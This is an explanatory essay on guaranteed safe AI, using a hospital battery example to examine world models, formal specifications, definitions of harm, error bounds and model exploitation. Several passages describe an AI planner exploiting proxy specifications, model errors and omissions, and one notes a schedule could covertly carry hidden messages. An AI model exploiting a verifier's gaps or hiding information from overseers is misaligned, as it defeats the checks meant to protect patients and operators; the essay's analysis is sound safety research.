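Suppose running the hospital for an hour uses between 15 and 25 units. A battery that starts in the full band ends the hour with between 45 and 85 units, so the simple model must allow it to stay full or drop to the middle band. A battery that starts in the middle band ends with between 5 and 55 units, so the model must allow it to stay there or become low.

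In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the set of charges that can follow the charge *x*, let *a* turn charges into bands, and let *g* give the bands that the simple model allows next. The abstraction is sound if

*a*(*f*(*x*)) ⊆ *g*(*a*(*x*)) for every charge *x*.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the probabilistic counterpart of this definition. Under either definition, anything impossible in the simple model is also impossible in the detailed one. The simple model has no step from full to low, so a full battery cannot be low an hour later. The verifier needs to check only three bands to establish this, although there are infinitely many possible charge levels.

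However, the simple model also allows things that cannot happen. A battery with 100 units always has at least 50 left after two hours, but the simple model allows it to go from full to middle to low. A verifier using this model will therefore reject some safe two-hour plans. If an engineer deleted the step from middle to low because it rarely occurs in practice, more plans would pass, but the abstraction would no longer be sound. A battery with 35 units could then run low even though its plan had a valid certificate.

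The physics-based approach, which Tegmark and Omohundro favour, would connect the model to fundamental physics through a series of such abstractions, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its best theories are completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also have to require the system to stay within the domain where the theories hold. Dalrymple and colleagues call the approach very ambitious and expect it to require an immense amount of computation.

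The paper also acknowledges in a footnote that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics, so people have to infer them from measurements, with suitable allowance for uncertainty. Even at W4, then, a model of anything that enters the human body would rest partly on ordinary biological data, as would any safety proof that uses the model.

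### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many world models have to include people, who are much harder to predict than devices such as batteries. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

They suggest modelling people with nondeterminism, meaning that the model lists what people might do without saying how likely each option is. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every behaviour on the list. In the hospital, the list might include staff switching on any combination of equipment in any hour, up to the capacity of the wiring. A plan that passes is safe even in the worst of these combinations, so nobody has to predict when the surgeons will operate.

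This works well when physical limits keep the list short, but it becomes very restrictive when people can do many things. If any pedestrian might step into the road, a car can only crawl past a crowded pavement. If any member of staff might sabotage the battery, no schedule is safe. So the modeller has to leave some behaviour out, and each exclusion is still a prediction about people. But "No pedestrian will leap in front of the car" is a much weaker prediction than a full model of pedestrians, and an auditor can easily read and dispute it.

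Sets of behaviours also offer a cautious way to handle an AI that talks to people. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, the proof holds however persuasive the message is. In practice, such a set would probably be far too broad for any useful plan to pass the check.

### A common language instead of a list of things

Models from different fields often need to be combined. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so a power grid model may need input from a disease model. Engineers might describe the grid with differential equations, while epidemiologists might describe the disease with random transitions between healthy and infected states.

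An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and how they can be related. Dalrymple rejects using a fixed one, citing the AI researcher Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the world's complexity is endless and that designers should build in methods for discovering it rather than a fixed description of it. ARIA therefore set out to develop a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which people and AI can define whatever things a particular application needs. Ordinary differential equations are a familiar example, since they provide a way to state how a variable changes, whether it is a voltage or a number of rabbits.

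Dalrymple wanted the language to generalise many existing ones, including differential equations, Markov processes (in which the next state depends on the present one and on chance), Petri nets (diagrams of how resources move between steps) and probabilistic programs. A model could be any rule for deducing facts about some observable quantities from facts about others. The model would have to be readable by human auditors and exact enough for a proof checker.

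Combining chance with unrestricted choice is awkward because their order in the model can change the proven risk. Suppose a storm cuts the power to one of a hospital's two wings, each with probability one half, and staff are free to start an operation in either wing. If the model puts the staff's choice after the power cut, in the worst case they always pick the wing without power, so the risk to the operation is 1. If it puts their choice first, they have to choose without knowing which wing will lose power, and the risk is one half. Participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether chance and choice could be combined so that the order would not matter.

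ARIA kept pursuing the common language after changing the programme's direction. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes basing it on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose. She reasons that circuits, Petri nets and computer programs can all be treated as diagrams, meaning objects related by specific rules. She compares the most ambitious version of the project to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for the SQL database language. A common language would make models easier to connect and check, but not more accurate.

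### Writing a specification

A specification can state any condition that the model's variables can express. One suitable notation is probabilistic computation tree logic, which combines probabilities with words about time such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The battery's limit would read

P≤0.001 [ F≤24 blackout ],

where F means "at some point" and the 24 is the number of hourly steps. In words, the probability of a blackout at some point in the next 24 hours is at most 0.001. The logic can also express conditions on what happens after a failure, for instance that from every state in which the line is down, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that power returns within four hours.

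Much of AI safety research expresses goals as reward functions, which give the AI a score to maximise. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, specifications can include conditions that reward functions typically cannot express, such as comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. It must be possible, at least in theory, to satisfy a specification completely, so it cannot be an open-ended score.

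The limit of 0.001 is meant to relieve "optimisation pressure". Once a plan meets it, the specification gives the AI no reason to reduce the risk further. If the goal were to make blackouts as rare as possible, the AI would always have more to do, such as filling the basement with batteries or taking over the power supply of the hospital next door.

A specification can forbid only what the model has variables for. The battery model has variables for the charge and the line but none for temperature, so nobody can write "the battery must not catch fire". A plan that overheats the battery could pass with a valid certificate. Adding a temperature variable would let the engineers write this condition, but they would then have to model how the battery heats up, and the verifier would have more states to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make verification easier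 and some specifications simpler to write, but its predictions may be less accurate.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from S0 to S7, again by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column applies these levels to the hospital.

| Level | The specification | For the hospital battery |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Any schedule goes ahead |
| S1 | Human judges follow their intuitions and preferences | Managers approve schedules that look safe to them |
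| S2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A language model decides whether a schedule "keeps patients safe" |
| S3 | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The blackout probability is at most 0.001 per day |
| S4 | A logical formula in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | No power cut affects a critically ill patient, and a network judges who is critically ill |
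| S5 | A combination of parts that AI writes and humans audit | AI drafts a rule for each ward and machine, and staff check them all |
| S6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties that take a lot of effort to formalise | No patient comes to harm through any fault in the power supply |
| S7 | A complete statement of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The schedule also respects everything else that anyone cares about |

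Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications at S3, for example that a robot avoids collisions or that a drone stays within a safe region. Specifications are much harder to write for a system that can do many different things. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Requiring only that the chatbot never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful would remove the need for that model, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

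In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann said the framework isn't suited to making a verifiably safe chatbot. Goldhaber agreed that this is true for now, but hoped the framework could spread beyond narrow applications as AI makes modelling easier. He was unsure whether anyone could encode a meaningful definition of harm.

Another option is to learn the specification from people's behaviour, but most kinds of data do not determine a single specification, even in unlimited quantity. For example, a manager who always charges the battery at night may want cheap electricity or a full battery for morning surgery. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but the two goals lead to different schedules on a day when electricity is cheapest at noon.

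### Defining harm

The battery specification limits all blackouts, including those that the AI had nothing to do with. Dalrymple suggests a narrower limit, on the harm that the AI adds:

P(harm with the AI, but no harm if the AI had done nothing) ≤ *p*.

Suppose an old timer already leaves the battery low for three hours a day, and the AI's plan keeps those hours and adds two more. If doing nothing means leaving the timer in place, only failures in the two added hours count, so the probability to compare with the limit is about 0.0002 instead of 0.0005. This seems fair to the AI's operator, who did not install the timer. The revised thesis still includes a limit of this kind as an example of a specification.

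The comparison needs more information than the odds of each outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss an example in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) in which a disease kills half of all untreated patients, while a treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. If all the patients it kills would have died anyway, the treatment harms nobody relative to doing nothing. If they would all have recovered, it harms 20 per cent. If the two outcomes are independent, it harms 10 per cent. The odds are the same in all three cases, so the modeller must also state how each patient's outcome with treatment is related to their outcome without it.

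Beckers and colleagues make the more basic objection that if doing nothing is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Likewise, an AI that is supposed to switch the hospital to battery power in an emergency could meet Dalrymple's limit by never switching. The limit therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the AI do its job.

Another problem arises when an AI causes terrible harm that would have happened anyway. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after failing to distinguish it from a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died even without the bombing, so Dalrymple's limit would count no harm.

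To avoid this result, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and choose a default utility *d*. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test of causation is whether the alternative would have led to the better outcome, but some other facts may be held as they actually were. In the drone's case, one such fact is that the rebels did not kill the refugees. With this fact held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the drone harmed them.

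Changing the default can reverse which option counts as less harmful, even when the medical facts stay the same. In another of their examples, a doctor can prescribe a medicine that keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5, or perform surgery that either cures the patient (utility 1) or, with a probability of 2 per cent, kills them (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medicine does harm of 0.5, because the patient stays half as well off as they could be, while the expected harm of surgery is at most 0.02. If the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.01.

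Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. For a gatekeeper, somebody must therefore choose a default for every kind of harm before the verifier can start.

The verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car avoids a stationary vehicle by swerving into a fence, which slightly injures the car's driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains only two options, to swerve or to carry on into a worse crash. In that model the car harms Bob, but not "strictly", because the alternative would have been worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him so that he can steer around the obstacle. If he is right that he could have done so safely, the car harmed him strictly. The manufacturer could get a more favourable verdict from the verifier by leaving Bob's option out of the model.

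Richens, Beard and Thompson propose a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which uses a default action instead of a default utility. Dalrymple's limit resembles this version, with inaction as the default. Richens and colleagues argue that the two definitions are more similar than they appear, because in simple cases strict harm is essentially their own measure with the worst result over all possible default actions and a cut-off added. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction in the patient. Under the rival definition there is no harm, because the doctor took the default action, although the patient is plainly worse off.

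Dalrymple and colleagues adopt the definition with a default utility as "an appealing starting point" but concede that using it in a complex world model would be challenging. Part of the challenge is computational. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, with a running time that probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect this to matter little in practice because most models of harm will be small, which may be true for a single accident but is doubtful for a national power grid.

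### Three applications compared

Dalrymple and colleagues list eight possible applications, and three of them show how much the difficulty varies.

The easiest case to state is translating a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust, because the rules of both languages can be written down exactly and people can list the kinds of security flaw to exclude. The world model consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and have none of the listed kinds of flaw.

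Even so, the two requirements can conflict. If the old program leaks a password on some input, an exact translation must leak it too. Someone has to decide on which inputs the programs may differ, but that question is manageable and has a definite answer.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is harder. The specification would reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxic substance and accept those that are useful for health. The harm is fairly clear, since people broadly agree on what counts as a deadly disease. But the world model has to relate molecular structures to disease, and biologists only partly understand this relationship.

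A model could compensate for missing knowledge by overestimating the danger. But as Ammann pointed out in The Cognitive Revolution interview, it is easy to write a toxicity model so uncertain that it approves nothing, which would prevent anyone from synthesising anything. With a better understanding of biology, the model could approve more sequences at the same level of risk. Until then, a useful screening system has to accept some chance of missing a dangerous sequence, or only check orders against a list.

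Stabilising the climate is the hardest of the three. An AI would propose geoengineering measures, and the verifier would establish that they keep the climate stable without damaging the health of the ecosystem. The model must predict how the climate responds to measures that nobody has tried on a large scale. Harm is also difficult to define, because "the health of the ecosystem" has no agreed formula and a measure that cools the planet might reduce rainfall in one region and increase it in another. Doing nothing is not a neutral baseline either, because greenhouse gases are still accumulating.

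In the revised thesis, Ammann lists climate modelling among the fields where verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. Showing that a climate model's assumptions fit together would help the scientists and officials who use it, but it would be a far weaker result than showing that a geoengineering plan is safe.

### Optimising a proxy for harm

When harm is too hard to define, engineers can replace it with something measurable that usually accompanies it. However, this proxy may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

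Suppose the hospital's specification requires the main switchboard to keep power, as a proxy for protecting patients. Keeping the switchboard on normally does protect them. But an AI that looks for the cheapest schedule might let the battery run almost flat and, if the line fails, cut off half the wards so that the remaining charge keeps the switchboard on. The proof would still be valid even though patients in those wards had no power.

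Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for an AI that is good at planning. But they argue that most other approaches to AI safety share this problem, because they also need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the AI should optimise. They expect AI to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases that satisfy one draft but not another. For example, someone comparing "the switchboard has power" with "every ward has power" would see the hospital's problem before the AI exploited it.

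The reply is correct, but it shows only that the alternatives have the same weakness. A specification that can be fully satisfied doesn't remove the pressure to exploit gaps in the rules either, because the AI still searches for the cheapest schedule that the rules permit. That search tends to lead to harmful savings that the rules fail to forbid.

Some methods also depend less on an explicit definition of harm. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had tried to argue Claude 3, an early Anthropic model, into doing something nominally harmful for a good cause, and it kept refusing. He wondered whether a model trained to have good character might behave more ethically than any rule people could encode. Ammann was enthusiastic about such training for systems that talk to people. But she objected to relying on it for the controls of a dam or a nuclear plant, because nobody knows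 how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation and the training doesn't provide a failure rate.

Her answer is convincing for a dam, where engineers can state most of the dangers as limits on water levels and flows. It is less convincing for an AI that gives medical or legal advice, because the formal specification would itself have to rely on a proxy.

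## When the model's predictions are inaccurate

A world model can include all the right variables and still predict their behaviour inaccurately. In the hospital example, the supply line may fail more often than the engineers think, or the battery may take longer to recharge. The certificate would still be valid relative to the model, so the hospital needs to know how far the real risk can exceed the certified risk.

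### How errors add up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification over *n* steps in the model, the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The model's first prediction is right with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is, the second is also right with probability at least 1 − ε, so both are right with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same reasoning, the first *n* predictions are all right with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If they are all right, the real course of events is one that the model allows, and the proof covers every course of events that the model allows.

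| Chance of an error per step (ε) | 24 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.976 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.999998 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

With hourly steps, 10,000 steps take about 14 months. For a controller that acts once a second, they take less than three hours.

A guarantee of 0.999 over 10,000 steps needs an ε of about 0.0000001, or one error in ten million steps. Engineers would find it very hard to establish this figure by observation. To be 95 per cent confident of it, they would have to see about 30 million steps in a row without an error, which would take some 3,400 years at one step per hour. They could pool records from thousands of hospitals, but only if the hospitals were alike in every way that affects the error rate.

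The bound also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given* that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the bound becomes 1 − *n*ε. The two bounds are nearly equal when *n*ε is small, but with an ε of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the weaker bound is zero instead of 0.37. This limit must also hold for the actions that this particular policy takes, which may be unusual.

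However, the bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every error caused a disaster. If the model gets the battery's charge slightly wrong on a quiet night, the hospital still has power.

### Errors in probabilities

A single event seldom proves a probabilistic model wrong. If the supply line fails, a model in which this had a probability of 0.0001 may still be perfectly accurate. For such models, ε must measure how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in reality. If the line fails with probability 0.0001 in the model and 0.0002 in reality, and everything else matches, the distance for that hour is 0.0001.

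The matching bound is

real risk ≤ certified risk + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

where ε must be at least as large as the distance in every situation that the plan can reach. To see why it holds, imagine running the model and the world side by side, with their random events linked so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε, so they stay together for all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An accident in the real world then happens either in a run where the two stay together, in which case it also happens in the model, or in a run where they separate.

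Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general version that only requires the states of the two systems to correspond to each other. They also proved that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. In their example, one system never reaches the bad state and the other moves there with probability ε at each step, so the first system's risk is always zero and the second's is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

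For the five-hour battery plan, the certified risk is 0.0005. With an ε of 0.0001, the extra term for 24 hours is about 0.0024, so the real risk could be as high as 0.0029, almost three times the limit of 0.001. If the only error is that the line fails twice as often as the model predicts, the real risk is 0.001. But an ε of 0.0001 also allows for other errors, such as a full battery that fails to switch on once in 10,000 hours. To keep the total within the limit, the engineers would need an ε of about 0.00002.

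How they measure closeness also matters. A weaker definition in the literature compares probabilities only for whole groups of linked states. If each state in a row is almost the same as the next, like battery charges of 100 per cent, 99 per cent and so on down to zero, this definition can put them all in one group. It may then treat a system that goes to the full end of the row as close to one that goes to the empty end. Bian and Abate give an example of two systems that count as close under this definition, however small ε is, even though one is certain to reach a given state within two steps and the other never reaches it.

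The guarantee also needs a time limit, because the bound approaches 1 as *n* grows, and a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that without a time limit the actual probabilities can be very different, since one system may be able to reach a state that a very similar system can never reach. A specification such as "there is never a blackout" therefore needs stronger assumptions about the model's errors than one about the next 24 hours.

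### Proving safety over a range

The general error term is crude because it allows for mistakes anywhere in the model. Engineers who know which numbers are uncertain can instead give a range for each one and require the plan to be safe for all values in those ranges.

The standard tool is the robust Markov decision process, which gives a set of probability distributions for each state and action, as in the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI. If the set is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each probability, the model is an interval Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the analysis as a game in which an opponent called "nature" picks the worst distribution in the set.

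The calculation works backwards from the end of the day, as for an ordinary model, but at each step the verifier first finds nature's worst choice. Suppose three things can happen in a certain hour:

- a blackout, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.0004
- a fault that slows recharging, between 0.01 and 0.05
- nothing unusual, between 0.9 and 1

The verifier starts by giving each outcome its lowest probability. These add up to 0.9101, which leaves 0.0899 to distribute, worst outcome first. The verifier adds 0.0003 to the blackout and then 0.04 to the fault, which brings both to their maximums. The last 0.0496 goes to the harmless outcome.

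Allowing for errors in the model's transition probabilities can take little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) report in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that a robust calculation can have the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one. Iyengar (2002) found in *Robust dynamic programming* that, for suitable sets of possible probabilities, the robust calculation needed only modestly more computation. Verification programs such as PRISM and Storm can already check interval models, which give ranges for transition probabilities.

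The main drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some plans. Suppose the hospital's engineers know only that the line's hourly failure probability is between 0.0001 and 0.0004. In the worst case, the five-hour plan has a blackout probability of about 0.002, twice the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects it. It would also reject a three-hour plan, which has a worst case of about 0.0012, but would accept a two-hour plan, which has a worst case of about 0.0008.

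If the true figure is 0.0001, the hospital could have used ten low-battery hours and still met the specification, and the two-hour plan carries only a fifth of the allowed risk. If each low-battery hour saves £20, using two hours instead of five costs £60 a day, or about £22,000 a year. An inspection that lowered the top of the range to 0.0002 would let the five-hour plan pass, so it would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than £22,000.

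Some plans are lost because the efficient methods assume rectangularity, which means that the probabilities in one situation do not restrict what they could be in others. Iyengar points out that this assumption is not always appropriate. Suppose the hospital has two supply lines, and the engineers know that one fails with probability 0.0001 per hour and the other with 0.0004, but not which is which. A plan with two low-battery hours on each line has a total risk just under 0.001 either way. Under rectangularity, both lines could have the higher failure rate, so the calculated risk is 0.0016 and the gatekeeper refuses the plan.

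The mistake is at least on the safe side, and dropping the assumption can make the calculation intractable. Suilen and colleagues report that even evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Rectangularity also helps the hospital because the proof still holds if the failure rate drifts from hour to hour within the range.

Engineers who have some idea of which values are likely can choose a less cautious requirement. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose operators have historical weather records. The operators can ask for a policy that is safe in a set of weather conditions with a combined probability of at least 99 per cent, rather than in all possible weather. More plans pass, but the guarantee depends on the weather records as well as on the drone.

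### Where the range comes from

A proof that covers a range of values is only useful if the true value is in that range. Iyengar builds his sets of values from confidence regions, a standard statistical method for finding the values that fit past data reasonably well. He notes that the user can choose any level of confidence.

Suppose the supply line has failed once in 12,000 hours, or about 16 months. The best estimate of the failure rate is about 0.00008 per hour, and a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.0004 with 95 per cent confidence. This method gives too low a limit up to one time in twenty, and the certified figure of 0.0008 does not account for this. It seems odd to certify a risk below one in a thousand on that basis. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the upper limit rises to nearly 0.0008 per hour, and a plan can pass with only one low-battery hour.

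The statistical method also matters. Suilen and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality for getting such ranges from data. It works for any probability, but for rare events it gives much wider ranges than necessary. With this method, the hospital would need about 20 million hours of records to get a margin of 0.0003 with 95 per cent confidence.

All these methods also depend on the future resembling the past, but the transformer is ageing, and the AI's schedule may load the line in a way nobody has tried. An engineer can widen the range to allow for this, but has to use judgement to decide how much.

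### How planners find a model's errors

An imperfect model can be much less reliable when an AI searches for the best plan than when the plan is fixed in advance, because the search tends to pick plans that the model overrates.

Suppose the battery model is accurate except on very cold nights, when recharging takes five hours instead of the predicted two. A random schedule would rarely depend on fast recharging on those nights. An AI looking for the cheapest schedule would use the battery heavily on them, because the model makes this look safe. Each time, the battery would be low for three hours longer than the certificate assumes.

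The more schedules a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the model has misjudged, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the model is right about 999 schedules in 1,000, and the ones it misjudges look cheaper than all the others. A planner that picks the cheapest-looking of ten random schedules has about a 1 per cent chance of picking a misjudged one. If it compares 5,000, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

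Researchers call this model exploitation. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase became established after work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) and Michael Janner and colleagues (2019), although engineers had described controllers as exploiting model errors since at least the 1990s.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in three published world models, all neural networks trained to predict how a scene would change after a series of actions. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door from one room to another. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted result was closest to the goal, and sampled new sequences similar to those. It repeated this 30 times. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator that stood in for the real world.

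On 148 Wall problems with one of the models, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the model predicted that the plans were still improving. The planner solved 122 of the problems at some point in the first 30 rounds, but its plans after round 30 failed on 64 of those.

To explain this, Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted advantage of one candidate plan over another was real. On average, the share was about 85 per cent in round 10 but 44 per cent by round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

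The errors came from a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, and its score on the usual accuracy test looked normal. But it predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true distance, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised the final success rate from 39 to 82 per cent.

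The effect varied across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved. Of the other six, four lost at most 8 per cent and two lost none.

Simple defences helped only partly. Restricting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent. The restriction made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because each action was ordinary and only the combination made the model's predictions inaccurate. Tian and colleagues also could not reliably identify the bad plans from the model's predictions, because the planner had selected those plans for their convincing predictions.

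A better defence was to train a small second network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and to penalise plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall to 76 per cent. But it did not significantly help the six combinations that seldom lost problems, and in one of them success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

These planners did not have to pass a safety check, and their models were opaque networks, which few proponents of guaranteed safe AI would accept for a dangerous system. But people can easily make an error of a factor of two in a handwritten model too, for instance by confusing units. The cheapest schedule that passes a safety check may well be cheap because the model underestimates its risk.

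*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. The theorem applies to models with finitely many states and actions, and to agents that can adjust their policies by arbitrarily small amounts. Setting aside models in which every policy scores the same, an imperfect model ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round unless it ranks all policies in their real-world order. If a small change of policy raises the score in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

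The theorem doesn't establish how bad the wrong choice is, and the loss may be trivial. A second result limits this loss, using a tight bound on how model errors affect a policy's score that Lobel and Parr proved in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). Let the score at each step be between 0 and 1, and let ε again be the largest distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones. If the agent plans fewer than about √(τ/ε) steps ahead, a policy that scores more than τ higher than another in the model never scores more than τ lower in reality. With an ε of 0.0001, τ is 0.01 for planning 10 steps ahead and 1 for planning 100 steps ahead. The possible loss grows with the square of the number of steps because an early error can affect the score at every later step.

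Model errors affect a gatekeeper less than an ordinary planner, because a gatekeeper compares each plan with a fixed limit and does not need to rank plans correctly. If ε covers every situation that any plan can reach, or if every range contains the true value, then every plan that passes is safe, however hard the AI has searched, but searching is dangerous when the model is accurate only on average.

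Ranges that come from data can have this weakness. Suppose a model has a separate upper limit on the failure rate for each of 1,000 situations, each at 95 per cent confidence. Up to 50 of these limits will typically be too low, and an AI looking for cheap plans will tend to prefer the situations with those limits. To be 95 per cent confident in all 1,000 limits at once, the engineers can require 99.995 per cent confidence in each. This widens the ranges, so the gatekeeper refuses more plans.

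### Is the world too chaotic to model?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every hour, an error of 0.001 in the starting state grows to about 1 after ten hours. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately gives only ten more hours of useful prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that much of the world may be chaotic, so that nobody could build an accurate enough model even in principle.

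Proponents of guaranteed safe AI say that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. Chaotic systems can also have some useful limits. For example, an engineer can calculate the most water that a dam's open gates could let through, even though nobody can predict the path of each drop. But where no such limit exists, the range of predicted outcomes becomes so wide that hardly any plan passes.

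Their more ambitious answer is about dangerous AI in particular. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and reliably carries them out. They argue that if an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it accurately enough.

The existence of reliable dangerous plans does little to show that useful plans could pass, because it often takes less knowledge to cause harm than to rule it out. An arsonist can reliably start a forest fire without knowing where it will spread, but a forester who wants approval for a controlled burn has to show that the fire will stay within certain boundaries. A gatekeeper whose model correctly represented large uncertainty would refuse the arsonist's plan, as it should, but it would also refuse the forester's. So the objection mainly casts doubt on the system's usefulness.

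The AI's ability to predict may also be in a neural network that nobody can turn into an explicit model. And an AI can do great damage by accident without predicting anything well, for example by managing a fishery with a bad estimate of how fast the fish breed.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that if the world is too complex to model, presumably no other approach could ensure safety either, since every approach relies on assumptions about the world. They are probably right that no other approach could guarantee safety. But people manage fisheries and forests without guarantees, by making small, reversible changes and watching what happens.

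## When the model leaves something out

Using a range of values can allow for a wrong estimate, but only of a quantity the model includes. In the battery model, a full battery always keeps the hospital powered through a line failure. A plan that keeps the battery full all day therefore has a certified blackout risk of zero, even if the engineers allow the line's failure rate to be anything from 0 to 1. If something the model leaves out can disable the battery, the certificate remains valid for the model, but the hospital can still lose power.

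### Missing variables, routes and actors

Suppose one day in a hundred is so hot that the battery's safety electronics shut it down, and that half of all line failures happen on those days. The line's average failure rate still matches the model's 0.0001 per hour. But on a hot day the rate is 0.005 per hour and the battery is off, so the chance of a blackout that day is about 11 per cent. Averaged over all days, the plan's risk is 0.0011, which is above the limit of 0.001 even though its certified risk is zero.

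Adding battery failures to the model without adding temperature hardly helps. The battery is out of action 1 per cent of the time, so an engineer might multiply 0.0001 by 0.01 and get a risk of one in a million per hour, or 0.000024 per day. The true risk is nearly fifty times higher, because the multiplication wrongly assumes that the two failures are independent.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example with the same condition. If two redundant parts each fail at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. A car's camera and laser scanner might each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times. If those failures were independent, both would miss the pedestrian once in a million times, but thick fog can make both fail at once.

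Engineers can drop the independence assumption by allowing every possible connection between the failures. This covers heatwaves, floods and causes that nobody has thought of, since it no longer matters why the battery fails. In the worst case, though, the battery is down whenever the line fails, so every plan has a daily risk of about 0.0024 and none passes.

A model can also have the right variables but leave out one of the ways the plan affects the world. The battery schedule affects the hospital through its electricity supply, but staff also read it, and the battery model doesn't represent what readers learn. If any five hours of the day can be the low-battery hours, there are 42,504 ways to choose them. The AI's choice could therefore carry about 15 bits of information a day, or about 700 characters of text a year, to anyone who knows the code.

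Software that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer that researchers described in 2014. Proofs about programs normally treat memory cells as independent, so a program may be able to change data that it was proved never to change.

A model can leave out people and other AIs that react to the plan. Suppose the line company learns that the hospital has a battery and moves the hospital to the bottom of its repair list. Repairs now take longer than the battery lasts, although neither the line nor the battery has changed. Or suppose ten hospitals use the same scheduling AI, all recharge their batteries in the cheapest hour, and overload a transformer they share. Each hospital has a valid certificate, but it is based on a model in which the line's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone's schedule. The modeller can list what people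 might do without assigning probabilities, but this helps only with the people the modeller has thought to include.

An AI looking for the cheapest plan will exploit omissions as well as wrong numbers, because its cost calculation leaves out anything that isn't in the model. If the model has no variable for battery wear, a schedule that wears the battery out in two years will appear to save money with no downside.

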